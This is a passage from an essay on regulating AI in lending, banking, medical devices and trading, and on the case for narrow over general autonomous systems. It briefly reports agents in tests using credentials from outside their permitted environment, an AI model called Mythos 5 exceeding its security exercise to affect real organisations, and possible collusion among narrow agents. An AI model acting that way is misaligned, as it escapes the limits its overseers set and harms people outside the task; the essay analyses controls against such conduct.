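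The draft's treatment of chatbots that help applicants is harder to defend. It leaves them outside the high-risk category, even if they tell applicants how particular answers might affect their chances of approval. If such a chatbot invents a rule that part-time workers don't qualify, some of those workers will never apply, so no audit of the bank's decisions will include them.

Colorado's act would cover the bank's scoring tool because it affects lending decisions. General-purpose language models are exempt only if nobody has specifically configured or marketed them for consequential decisions and their usage policy forbids such use, according to National Law Review's *Colorado's New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making for Consequential Decisions* (2026). This may leave a gap if an officer breaks the vendor's policy by pasting an application into an ordinary chatbot. The bank could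 argue that the chatbot is exempt, and the applicant might get no notice. A regulator could reply that a prompt asking for a credit score configures the chatbot for that purpose.

| What the lender does | EU high-risk rules | Colorado's law |
|---|---|---|
| Builds a mortgage score on a rented model | High-risk; the lender is the provider | Covered |
| Pastes mortgage applications into an ordinary chatbot | High-risk; the vendor's marketing decides who is the provider | Unclear if the vendor forbids this use |
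| Scores applicants for holiday loans only | Not high-risk | Probably covered |
| Uses logistic regression for mortgages | Disputed, but probably high-risk | Probably covered |
| Offers a chatbot that helps people fill in the form | Not high-risk | Probably not covered unless it affects the decision |

Colorado's rights suit errors that an applicant can recognise. If the chatbot misread an income of $52,000 as $25,000, an explanation could reveal it and a correction could fix it. But an applicant can't tell from one refusal that the score is biased against a group. The impact assessments in the 2024 law were a better way to look for such bias. The new law dropped them, although lenders can still be liable under existing discrimination law.

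Model-level duties alone would do little for these applicants. A developer can document its model and test it for help with cyberattacks without finding out whether it scores part-time workers fairly. But many lenders may rent the same model, and each may have too few applicants to notice a bias. Suppose a small lender sees 100 applicants from each of two equally creditworthy groups, and the chatbot causes it to approve 60% of one and 55% of the other. The standard error of the difference is

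√(0.6 × 0.4/100 + 0.55 × 0.45/100) ≈ 0.07,

or seven percentage points, so a gap of five could easily be chance. Across 50 such lenders, the standard error falls to about one point, and the same gap would be hard to dismiss. A credit regulator could pool the lenders' results without any power over the developer, but it would need to know which lenders use which model and whether they give it similar instructions.

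## Rules for banks, medical devices and trading

Banks, device makers and trading firms used narrow systems long before chatbots existed, and regulators have written rules for all three. Some of these rules work only if someone knows what the system is for and can recognise a correct output. Others limit the damage a system can do, whatever it produces, so they may be easier to apply to generative systems.

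### How banks check a model

Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan, how much money to hold against losses and which payments look fraudulent. From 2011 to 2026, the main US guidance on these models was SR 11-7. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, traces SR 11-7 to the 2008 financial crisis. Before the crisis, banks had relied on models that underestimated how closely losses would move together under stress.

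A bank might use a model to estimate the chance that a borrower will default on a mortgage. A reviewer first checks the model's conceptual soundness, meaning whether its method, data and assumptions suit mortgages. Outcomes analysis compares the estimates with actual defaults. Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model is getting worse as the economy or the bank's customers change.

Suppose the model gives each of 10,000 borrowers a 2% chance of defaulting within a year, so the bank expects 200 defaults. If borrowers default independently, the standard deviation is

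√(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 14,

and 260 defaults would be strong evidence that the model is too optimistic. But a recession hits many borrowers at once, so 260 defaults could also mean an adequate model in a bad year. A validator who assumed independence would be repeating the mistake banks made before 2008.

Banks also need what regulators call effective challenge, which means criticism from people who understand the model, can judge it objectively and have enough influence to get it changed.

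### The 2026 guidance and what it leaves out

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) replaced the 2011 guidance. The OCC, which supervises national banks, announced the change in *Model Risk Management* (2026). The new text defines a model as a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into "quantitative estimates". It excludes simple arithmetic, such as a spreadsheet sum, and fixed rules that aren't based on such theories. It also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators call "novel and rapidly evolving".

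The guidance defines the systems it covers by their output, but excludes generative AI because of its technology. It normally applies when a large bank estimates default risk with logistic regression, but not when the bank gets the same estimate from a rented language model, even though the bank could test both on the same borrowers. Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, it is the logistic regression that may not be covered.

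The guidance is also weaker than before for the models it does cover. It sets no enforceable standards, and regulators won't criticise a bank just for not following it, though they can still act against unsafe or unlawful practices. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reports that regulators now consider the guidance most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets, up from $1 billion. The new version keeps conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and monitoring, but drops the detailed advice on analysing overrides, the cases where staff set a model's output aside. That is a loss, because override records are one of the few ways to find out whether human review helps.

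The new text also puts less weight on the validator's independence and more on how rigorous the review is. A rigorous reviewer who reports to the model's developer might still find the faults but have a harder time insisting on fixes.

For generative systems and agents, the regulators tell banks to rely on their general risk management. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, another opinion article, calls excluding these systems an honest response to a real difficulty. It argues that validation before deployment is "nearly impossible" because vendors keep updating their models and users keep finding new uses for them. This claim seems right for an open chat window but too strong for narrower uses, such as summarising complaints with a fixed version of a model.

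The earlier American Banker article accepts that the old framework didn't fit language models, but objects to removing it without a replacement. Under the 2011 guidance, each model had a named owner and an independent validator. The article's best argument is that when several agents work on one process, one agent's output becomes another's input, so an error can spread without anyone being clearly responsible for it.

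In April the regulators promised to issue a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI. In June, CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* still described the request as planned. The regulators don't appear to have issued it by early December. The FDIC has published a separate request about its examinations of banks' information technology, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

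### What bank examiners look for instead

Banks already use AI in credit underwriting, without waiting for new guidance. In a report quoted in Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), the OCC said banks may consider using more generative and agentic AI for "material financial decisions".

In November 2026 the OCC gave its examiners a framework for these systems, called *Super Intelligence* (2026) after the US government's new name for AI. It creates no new requirements, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it, but it indicates what examiners may ask about.

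The OCC (2026) suggests classifying each use by its potential consequences, how much authority the bank gives the system and how closely people supervise it, rather than by how advanced the technology is. A simple rules-based agent that can start payments could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts. The framework has four illustrative risk tiers. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) lists real-time credit decisions among the OCC's examples for the top tier, and AI-assisted underwriting and customer messages sent by an agent among those for the second.

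Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) lists seven factors that determine the tier: the consequences of a decision, whether the bank can reverse it, the impact on customers or finances, autonomy, data sensitivity, explainability and provenance. An examiner could assess the first five without knowing whether the system was generative. Most of the factors would therefore work just as well for a credit-scoring model, even though the OCC wrote the framework mainly for generative systems and agents.

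Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) explains that banks can also describe a system's purpose as testable limits. For example, a customer service agent might be allowed to answer account questions and book appointments, but not to waive fees. The OCC adds that acting outside the approved purpose may count as a control failure even if the result looks reasonable. Such limits make part of an open-ended job easier to test, because the tester only has to check whether the agent waived a fee, not whether the customer deserved the waiver.

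A bank can also check some of what an agent tells customers. The OCC warns about invented fees, rates, account details and policies. A program could compare any fee in a draft message with the bank's current price list before the message goes out. It would be much harder to check automatically whether the agent had recommended a suitable account.

The OCC's framework is stricter about human review than a rule that only requires a person to be present. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) says that reviewers may need the expertise, information, time and authority to reject or halt an action, and that approving large volumes of actions can undermine oversight. Steptoe adds that validating a system once may not be enough if its outputs vary or a vendor changes it.

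The three federal regulators were already asking banks what limits they place on AI agents, whether they can trace an agent's decisions and how they would shut one down, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). New York's banking regulator opened its own inquiry into AI agents in consumer finance on 3 December, according to Hill's *NY Probes Risks Of Agentic AI Use In Consumer Finance* (2026).

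### Medical devices and the stated use

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software, according to their intended use. Most developers who need the FDA's clearance get it by showing that their device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The two must have the same intended use, and any new technology in the developer's device cannot raise different questions of safety or effectiveness. Developers of a new kind of device with low or moderate risk can use a route called De Novo. The riskiest devices need full approval.

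A stated use such as estimating the risk of sepsis in hospital patients gives testers a clear target, whereas answering clinicians' questions does not.

Developers of machine-learning devices often want to retrain them, but they normally need to return to the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Under a 2022 law, they can instead agree changes with the FDA in advance through a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes, their risks and how the developer will test each one.

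Suppose a sepsis score detects 80% of cases. Its developer could agree to retrain it every year and to release each new version only if it still detects at least 80% without a higher rate of false alarms. The developer couldn't use this plan to turn the score into a tool for choosing antibiotics, because that would be a new use.

Such a plan is hard to write for a device built on a language model rented from a vendor, because the vendor may replace the model without explaining what changed, and no single measure covers everything the device might write. The developer could still promise to keep to one version of the model and to release a new one only if it passed a fixed set of tests, though the tests couldn't cover every question users might ask.

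The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed generative devices at its first meeting, in November 2024. Its members stressed monitoring after release as well as testing beforehand. In November 2025 the committee considered generative devices for mental health, including a hypothetical chatbot that gives therapy to adults with depression. The FDA asked how its advice would change if people could get the chatbot without a prescription, or if children used it. Advisers saw possible benefits for people who can't get a therapist, but worried about how a chatbot would respond to someone at risk of suicide. By then the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI, but no generative device for mental health.

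Hospitals can use many generative assistants without the FDA's authorisation, because US law excludes most administrative and record-keeping software from its definition of a device. The law also excludes some software that advises clinicians, if they can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Such review is a weak safeguard when the advice leaves something out.

### Trading limits and Knight Capital

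In 2024 Michael Hsu, then acting head of the OCC, compared banks' use of AI with the history of electronic trading. He described three stages in both, with computers first providing information for people's decisions, then helping people act, and finally acting themselves (ABA Banking Journal, *Hsu*, 2024). Trading firms reached the last stage years ago, and their regulators had to find controls for software that acts faster than anyone can review its actions.

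The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted its Market Access Rule in 2010. The rule requires brokers to have automatic controls that block orders above preset credit or capital limits, and orders that look like errors because of their price or size or because they duplicate others. The broker must control these limits itself, not the customer sending the orders.

EU rules that took effect in 2018 require firms that trade by algorithm to limit the price, value and volume of orders and the number of messages they send. Firms also need a kill function that can immediately cancel all their unexecuted orders, and monitoring that raises an alert within five seconds of a problem.

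People can apply these controls without knowing whether a trade is wise. Their importance was clear on 1 August 2012, when Knight Capital, a large US broker, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes.

Knight had been installing new code on eight servers that handled customers' orders, and a technician missed one of them. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on a function Knight stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. When orders arrived with that setting on, seven servers ran the new code and the eighth ran the old function. The old function was supposed to split a large order into small ones and stop once it had bought or sold enough. But a change to the code in 2005 had disconnected the part that kept count, so the function kept sending orders. While handling 212 customer orders, Knight made about 4 million trades. It ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares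 it didn't want, and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares that it didn't own.

Knight's loss came from a faulty software deployment rather than a poorly chosen objective like the one that made the boat circle for points. An enforced limit on Knight's total position would have reduced the loss whatever the cause. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares built up, but hadn't connected it to anything that could stop orders. Limits on single orders wouldn't have helped much, since the 4 million trades averaged only about 100 shares each.

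Staff also had a chance to prevent the loss, because Knight's systems sent 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened. Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made those servers run the old function too. A stop function helps in such a situation because staff can use it before they understand what has gone wrong. In 2013 Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under the Market Access Rule.

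### Which limits work for agents

Many of these controls can be adapted for an AI agent. According to Greenberg Traurig, the OCC's framework mentions limits on how often an agent can act, automatic circuit breakers, kill switches and giving an agent only the permissions it needs. If a bank lets an agent issue refunds of up to $100 each, 10,000 unjustified $100 refunds would lose the bank $1 million without breaking that limit. Also limiting total refunds to $5,000 a day would cap the daily loss at that amount, whether the cause was a fabricated policy, a malicious instruction or a bug.

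| Control | Does someone need to know the right output? | Does someone need to know the use? |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes analysis | Yes, from what happens later | Yes |
| Review of conceptual soundness | No | Yes |
| FDA clearance | Usually, to measure errors | Yes |
| Changes agreed in advance | Usually, to show that the new version is no worse | Yes |
| Independent challenge | No | Not in advance, though reviewers need to learn how people use the system |
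| Restricted permissions | No | Roughly, to decide what access the system needs |
| Limits on amounts and numbers of actions | No, but the actions must be countable | Roughly, to set a sensible limit |
| Stop function | No | No |

The last three controls suit agents best, but they prevent only some kinds of harm. A limit of 50 emails a day doesn't prevent an agent from emailing a customer the wrong mortgage rate. A stop function can't undo what an agent has already done, just as the EU's kill function cancels only orders that haven't yet gone through. Stopping an agent can also harm customers who depend on the service, so a bank needs staff or another system ready to take over.

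Agents can also look for a way around a limit, which Knight's software couldn't do. In tests, some have used credentials from outside the environment they were supposed to stay in. A bank should therefore enforce limits in a payment system that the agent can't change, rather than in the agent's instructions. The SEC's rule similarly puts brokers in control of their customers' limits.

Limits are harder for a bank to apply when the agent belongs to someone else. If a customer gives an AI assistant a banking password, the bank's systems can't tell the assistant from the customer. In October 2026 JPMorgan Chase, Charles Schwab and Citigroup said they don't let outside agents act in customers' accounts, according to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents*. Wells Fargo allows such agents but treats everything they do as authorised by the customer,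 so a customer whose agent sends money to the wrong person may have to bear the loss.

Banks have a financial reason for blocking agents as well as a security one. An agent could automatically move a customer's savings from an account paying about 0.1% interest to one paying 3.3% or more. By one estimate, such transfers could cost banks $47 billion a year. A separate login for agents would address the security problem without a complete ban, because a bank could then set lower limits for the agent than for the customer. Schwab is developing connections that would let agents read account information but not move money. These would prevent unauthorised payments, but also stop agents from moving savings to a higher-paying account.

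## The case for preferring narrow systems

Spending limits and stop functions control an agent once a company has decided to use one. Some researchers want to intervene earlier, by having society build mostly specialised systems and restrict or forbid those that are both general and autonomous.

### Where the argument comes from

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) pictured advanced AI as a large collection of services rather than a single agent with goals. Each service would do a bounded job, such as translating text or designing a machine part. Developing new services would be one of these jobs, so the collection could keep gaining abilities without any one system being good at everything. In slides from the same year, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, Drexler called the model mostly descriptive, because AI developers already worked roughly this way, and only partly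 prescriptive, because safety was a reason to continue.

Aguirre (2025) argues in *Keep the Future Human* that the danger lies in systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A program that bids in auctions is autonomous but neither general nor especially capable, and AlphaGo is very capable but only plays Go. Aguirre calls controllable systems like these Tool AI. Aguirre would also allow systems with two of the three properties, such as a capable general model that can do little by itself, but under closer management.

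For systems with all three, Aguirre proposes strict liability, which makes developers pay for harm even if nobody proves they were careless. A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system is weak, narrow or passive. Governments would also cap the computation that goes into a model, initially at 10²⁷ operations.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio made a milder version of the case to Canada's parliament. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, he said that requiring more oversight of general-purpose systems would encourage developers to build specialised ones, and that these are what most applications in business, science and medicine need.

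The combined argument depends on four claims:

1. Specialised systems can provide most of the benefits people want from AI.
2. They are easier to test and to keep within limits.
3. The gravest risks arise only when a system is both general and autonomous.
4. Laws and incentives can get developers to choose specialised systems.

### Scientist AI, a predictor without goals

Bengio has also proposed a system that is general but isn't an agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, the ability to act, and goals, and that removing any one of these would prevent most ways of losing control of it. The proposed system, Scientist AI, would keep the intelligence but have no goals, and would only answer questions with probabilities.

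One part of it, the world model, produces theories that could explain the data. It gives each theory a weight proportional to

(probability of the data if the theory is true) × 2^(−length of the theory in bits).

If two theories fit the data equally well and one takes ten fewer bits to state, the shorter one gets 1,024 times the weight. The other part, the inference machine, answers a question by taking the weighted average of the theories' answers.

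Suppose a hospital's AI agent wants to delete what looks like a duplicate patient record, and the hospital uses a Scientist AI to check its actions. One theory, with a weight of 0.9, is that the record really is a duplicate, so deleting it has a 0.1% chance of causing harm. The other, with a weight of 0.1, is that two patients share a name, which makes the chance 60%. The average is

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 60% ≈ 6.1%.

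If the hospital blocks anything above 1%, the deletion doesn't go ahead. A system that relied only on the likelier theory would have reported 0.1%, and the deletion would have gone ahead.

In July 2026 Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, published a formal safety case for the predictor, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026). LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) explains that training never rewards the system for the real-world consequences of its answers, so it has no incentive to manipulate anyone. Ordinary next-word prediction also has this property, but LawZero worries that a model that imitates people will pick up their drives. The predictor's training data therefore distinguish between a statement being true and someone having made it. If many people in the data say that the Earth is flat, the system should conclude that many people hold a false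 belief.

LawZero says that its argument rests on assumptions, which it proposes to test. The argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or agents built on top of the predictor. The omission of agents is important because building one takes so little. A program could ask the predictor how likely each possible action a is to achieve some goal, then carry out

a* = argmax P(goal achieved | a).

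Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user could build an optimiser from the predictor. Goodhart's law would then apply to any errors in the predictor's estimates.

### Whether specialised systems provide most of the benefits

Aguirre claims that Tool AI can give people almost everything they want. Protein and weather models such as AlphaFold and GenCast are good evidence for this. AlphaFold used about a hundred-thousandth of the computing power that went into GPT-4, according to Aguirre. Kerry and Mishra add that most systems for driving and medical imaging are also specialised models.

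In each of these successes, however, developers had a large store of measurements and a fairly clear way to score the answers. A lot of what people want from AI meets these conditions less well. No one has a narrow model that can summarise any hospital stay without first learning a great deal of general language. Aguirre points out that even driving is narrow only in name, because a car needs extensive knowledge of the world to be reliable enough for the road.

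Mathematics is a harder case for the argument, because breadth evidently didn't stop general models from doing specialised work there extremely well, even though the field seems ideal for a specialised system, since a proof checker can score every attempt. A general model formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and in 2026 general models also solved long-standing open problems.

This counts against Drexler's picture more than against Aguirre's, because Aguirre's Tool AI includes general systems that don't act independently. But the many agents that worked on Fermat's theorem are hard to describe as passive.

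Aguirre's fallback argument is that if general, autonomous AI does offer some enormous extra benefit, people can still have it later, once someone can build it safely, whereas a catastrophe can't be undone. This is reasonable, but Aguirre accepts that delay would also postpone cures for diseases, and some patients can't wait. How much delay to accept therefore depends on how likely the catastrophe is, and people disagree greatly about that.

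### A narrow program that designed poisons

Narrow systems do have clearer tests, but a 2022 experiment showed how little these can reveal about misuse.

The drug company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals had been invited to speak at a Swiss arms-control conference about how criminals or governments might abuse AI for drug discovery. Its researchers said the thought had never struck them before. To prepare, they took a program that generates possible drug molecules and reversed one part of its scoring, as King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) describes. In simplified form, the program had been looking for molecules with a high value of

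(predicted usefulness) − w × (predicted toxicity),

where w is the weight given to toxicity. The researchers changed the minus sign to a plus. In under six hours the program generated about 40,000 molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic. They included a known nerve agent that can kill in a dose of a few salt-sized grains, as well as new molecules that scored as even more toxic. Nobody made any of them.

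The program had a fixed objective and was about as narrow as a generative system can be. It would probably have passed any sensible test of whether it could design medicines. Better predictions of toxicity would have made it better at designing both medicines and poisons. Testing could show how well the program worked, but its limits depended on who controlled the scoring formula.

Some chemists and data scientists think the experiment caused too much alarm. von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, calls the fear unreasonable, partly because the world already has plenty of chemical weapons. *Security challenges by AI-assisted protein design* quotes Kosal, who points out that an attacker would still have to make the substance, handle it safely and turn it into a weapon. These steps are difficult for known chemicals and harder for new ones whose properties nobody has studied. *Drugging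 the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design, draws the narrower conclusion that such a program is easy to redirect. It is still unknown whether the new molecules are as toxic as predicted.

These replies reduce the danger without removing it. The researchers warned that many companies will make chemicals to order with few checks, so a buyer might not need much laboratory skill. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* distinguishes between ordinary people, governments, and small committed groups such as the Aum Shinrikyo cult, which released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Most ordinary people couldn't use a new molecule's design, and a government could rebuild the data and models, so safeguards are probably most useful against the small groups.

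One safeguard is to leave the most dangerous chemical data out of training. Another, which the researchers recommended, is to give outsiders access through an online interface instead of handing them the model. Narrowness also makes the outputs easier to screen. Every output is a molecule, so the owner can run a toxicity prediction on each one before releasing it, whereas a chatbot can express dangerous advice in many different ways. But screening works only while the owner keeps control of the program, and a small model is easy to copy and needs little computing power to run.

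### Loss of control and misuse are different risks

The drug program was neither general nor autonomous, so it is also a counterexample to the claim that the gravest risks require both generality and autonomy. Aguirre partly accepts this, writing in a footnote that an expert virology system should probably face stricter rules even if it is narrow and passive. A cap on computing power wouldn't cover such a system if it needed as little as AlphaFold did.

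The claim is much stronger if it covers only loss of control, where an AI system pursues something its owners don't want and they can't stop it. Bengio and colleagues write mostly about this risk. When Mythos 5 went beyond its security exercise and affected real organisations, it needed a wide range of technical skills and the freedom to use them. A molecule generator can't do anything comparable, whatever its scoring formula.

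Combining narrow systems could bring back some of the risk. Bengio and colleagues warn that narrow agents might collude, and Drexler acknowledged that a collection of services could help someone build a dangerous agent. Oversight would then have to cover how the systems are connected as well as each system.

Misuse may also be the larger danger. In an interview with Wiblin recorded in April 2026, Bengio said that a small group using AI to seize power is probably more likely than loss of control, partly because he now sees a technical way to avoid losing control. If so, a policy aimed at generality and autonomy addresses the less likely catastrophe, and a perfectly obedient narrow system for surveillance could help a small group seize power.

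Others reject the premise that advanced AI will be so hard to control. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organisations to stay in charge without drastic intervention, and controlling AI to become a growing part of people's jobs. They argue that policies designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary, though important, technology. One of their concerns is inequality, and a rule that left advanced AI to a few licensed companies might well increase it.

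### The pressure to turn tools into agents

Even if specialised tools are safer, developers may not stick with them. Holden Karnofsky, who popularised the idea of tool AI, described a tool as software that works out the best action and shows it to the user. An agent would carry out that action itself, so turning this kind of tool into an agent can mean changing only the last step.

Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, gives two reasons to expect that developers will make the change. One is economic. If a person's review takes up a fraction h of the time a job needs, then speeding up everything else can never make the job more than

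1/h

times faster. Suppose a doctor needs nine minutes to write a summary unaided and 4.5 minutes to edit an AI draft. Even if the draft appears instantly, the doctor can only double their output. Removing the doctor removes that limit, and the temptation grows as the AI improves. In a form of chess where people and programs played as teams, the human players eventually lost more games through their own mistakes than they won through their judgement.

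Gwern's other reason is that acting makes a system more intelligent. A system that can choose which data to look at, run experiments and learn from the results should beat one that learns from a fixed dataset. AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves, then became superhuman by playing against itself. Gwern adds that an agent can always choose not to act, so with enough experience it should do at least as well as a tool.

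The argument about intelligence is weaker than it seems. AlphaGo needed to act during training, but only inside a game, and the finished program could only choose Go moves. Developers can train a system through trial and error without giving it access to a bank account afterwards. The economic argument is harder to answer because it concerns what customers will pay for.

The commercial record since then mostly supports Gwern. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, says that companies are making their models more agent-like because users want it. Bengio told Wiblin much the same, and plans to follow the Scientist AI guardrail with an agent that has similar safety guarantees. His plan suggests that demand for agents is strong, since he is a leading critic of building them. LawZero had raised about $35 million at the time of the interview, and training a model to compete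 with the best would cost billions.

The record on specialised systems is more mixed. Kerry and Mishra describe large companies releasing more small, specialised models, but they also find generative tools taking over work such as fraud detection and medical imaging. In a survey they cite, the gap between the share of companies using any AI and the share using generative AI shrank from 22 percentage points to 7 in a year. Often a generative model is the front end and specialised systems do the work behind it, which is fairly close to what Drexler described.

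Gwern concedes that law and the fear of rare disasters can slow the move to agents. The banks that block customers' agents are one sign of this, though they also have deposits to protect. The FDA has authorised many AI devices, which suggests that approval for a stated use can sustain a market for narrow products.

Aguirre's strict liability might have a similar effect, but we can't tell from the existing record how developers would respond to it. The cap on computing power would weaken unless governments kept lowering it. Aguirre cites a study in which the computation needed for a given level of image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same rate held for the most capable models, a developer could do with 10²⁷ operations after five years what would have taken nearly 10²⁹ at the start.

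### A general model with one task

One compromise is to give a general model a single job and few permissions. Bengio suggested something like this to Canada's parliament, saying that a general model specialised until it knows about only a few questions becomes "much more innocuous". Drexler argued that a translation service could safely draw on broad knowledge of the world, because what matters is how narrowly the service is focused. Aguirre suggests using perhaps half of a fixed computing budget for general training and the rest for a narrow range of tasks.

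If the hospital's assistant can only read one patient's record and save a draft summary, it is easier to test and can't email anyone or change a prescription. It also keeps the general command of language that makes its summaries readable, and that a model trained only on discharge summaries might lack.

How much safety this adds depends on how the developer narrows the model. An instruction to write only summaries leaves the model's other abilities in place, and the players of AI Dungeon showed how easily users can get past such a restriction. Permissions enforced by separate software are stronger, but they don't stop the model from writing something dangerous in the draft itself. The strongest option is to train a smaller model on a larger one's answers to a single kind of task, so that it never acquires most of the larger model's other abilities. Someone still has to check which abilities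 it did acquire.

If lawmakers adopted the lighter liability Aguirre proposes for narrow systems, they would need to decide which of these methods qualify. They could sensibly require the developer to show how hard the restriction is to undo, including for someone who has the model's weights. Otherwise a company could qualify by adding a sentence to the model's instructions.

All of these methods also require someone to build the general model first. Its developer still has the unrestricted version. Thieves could steal it, it may misbehave during testing, and another customer may be running it with far more permissions. A hospital can make its own use of the model reasonably safe, but that doesn't make the systems that most worry Aguirre and Bengio any safer.
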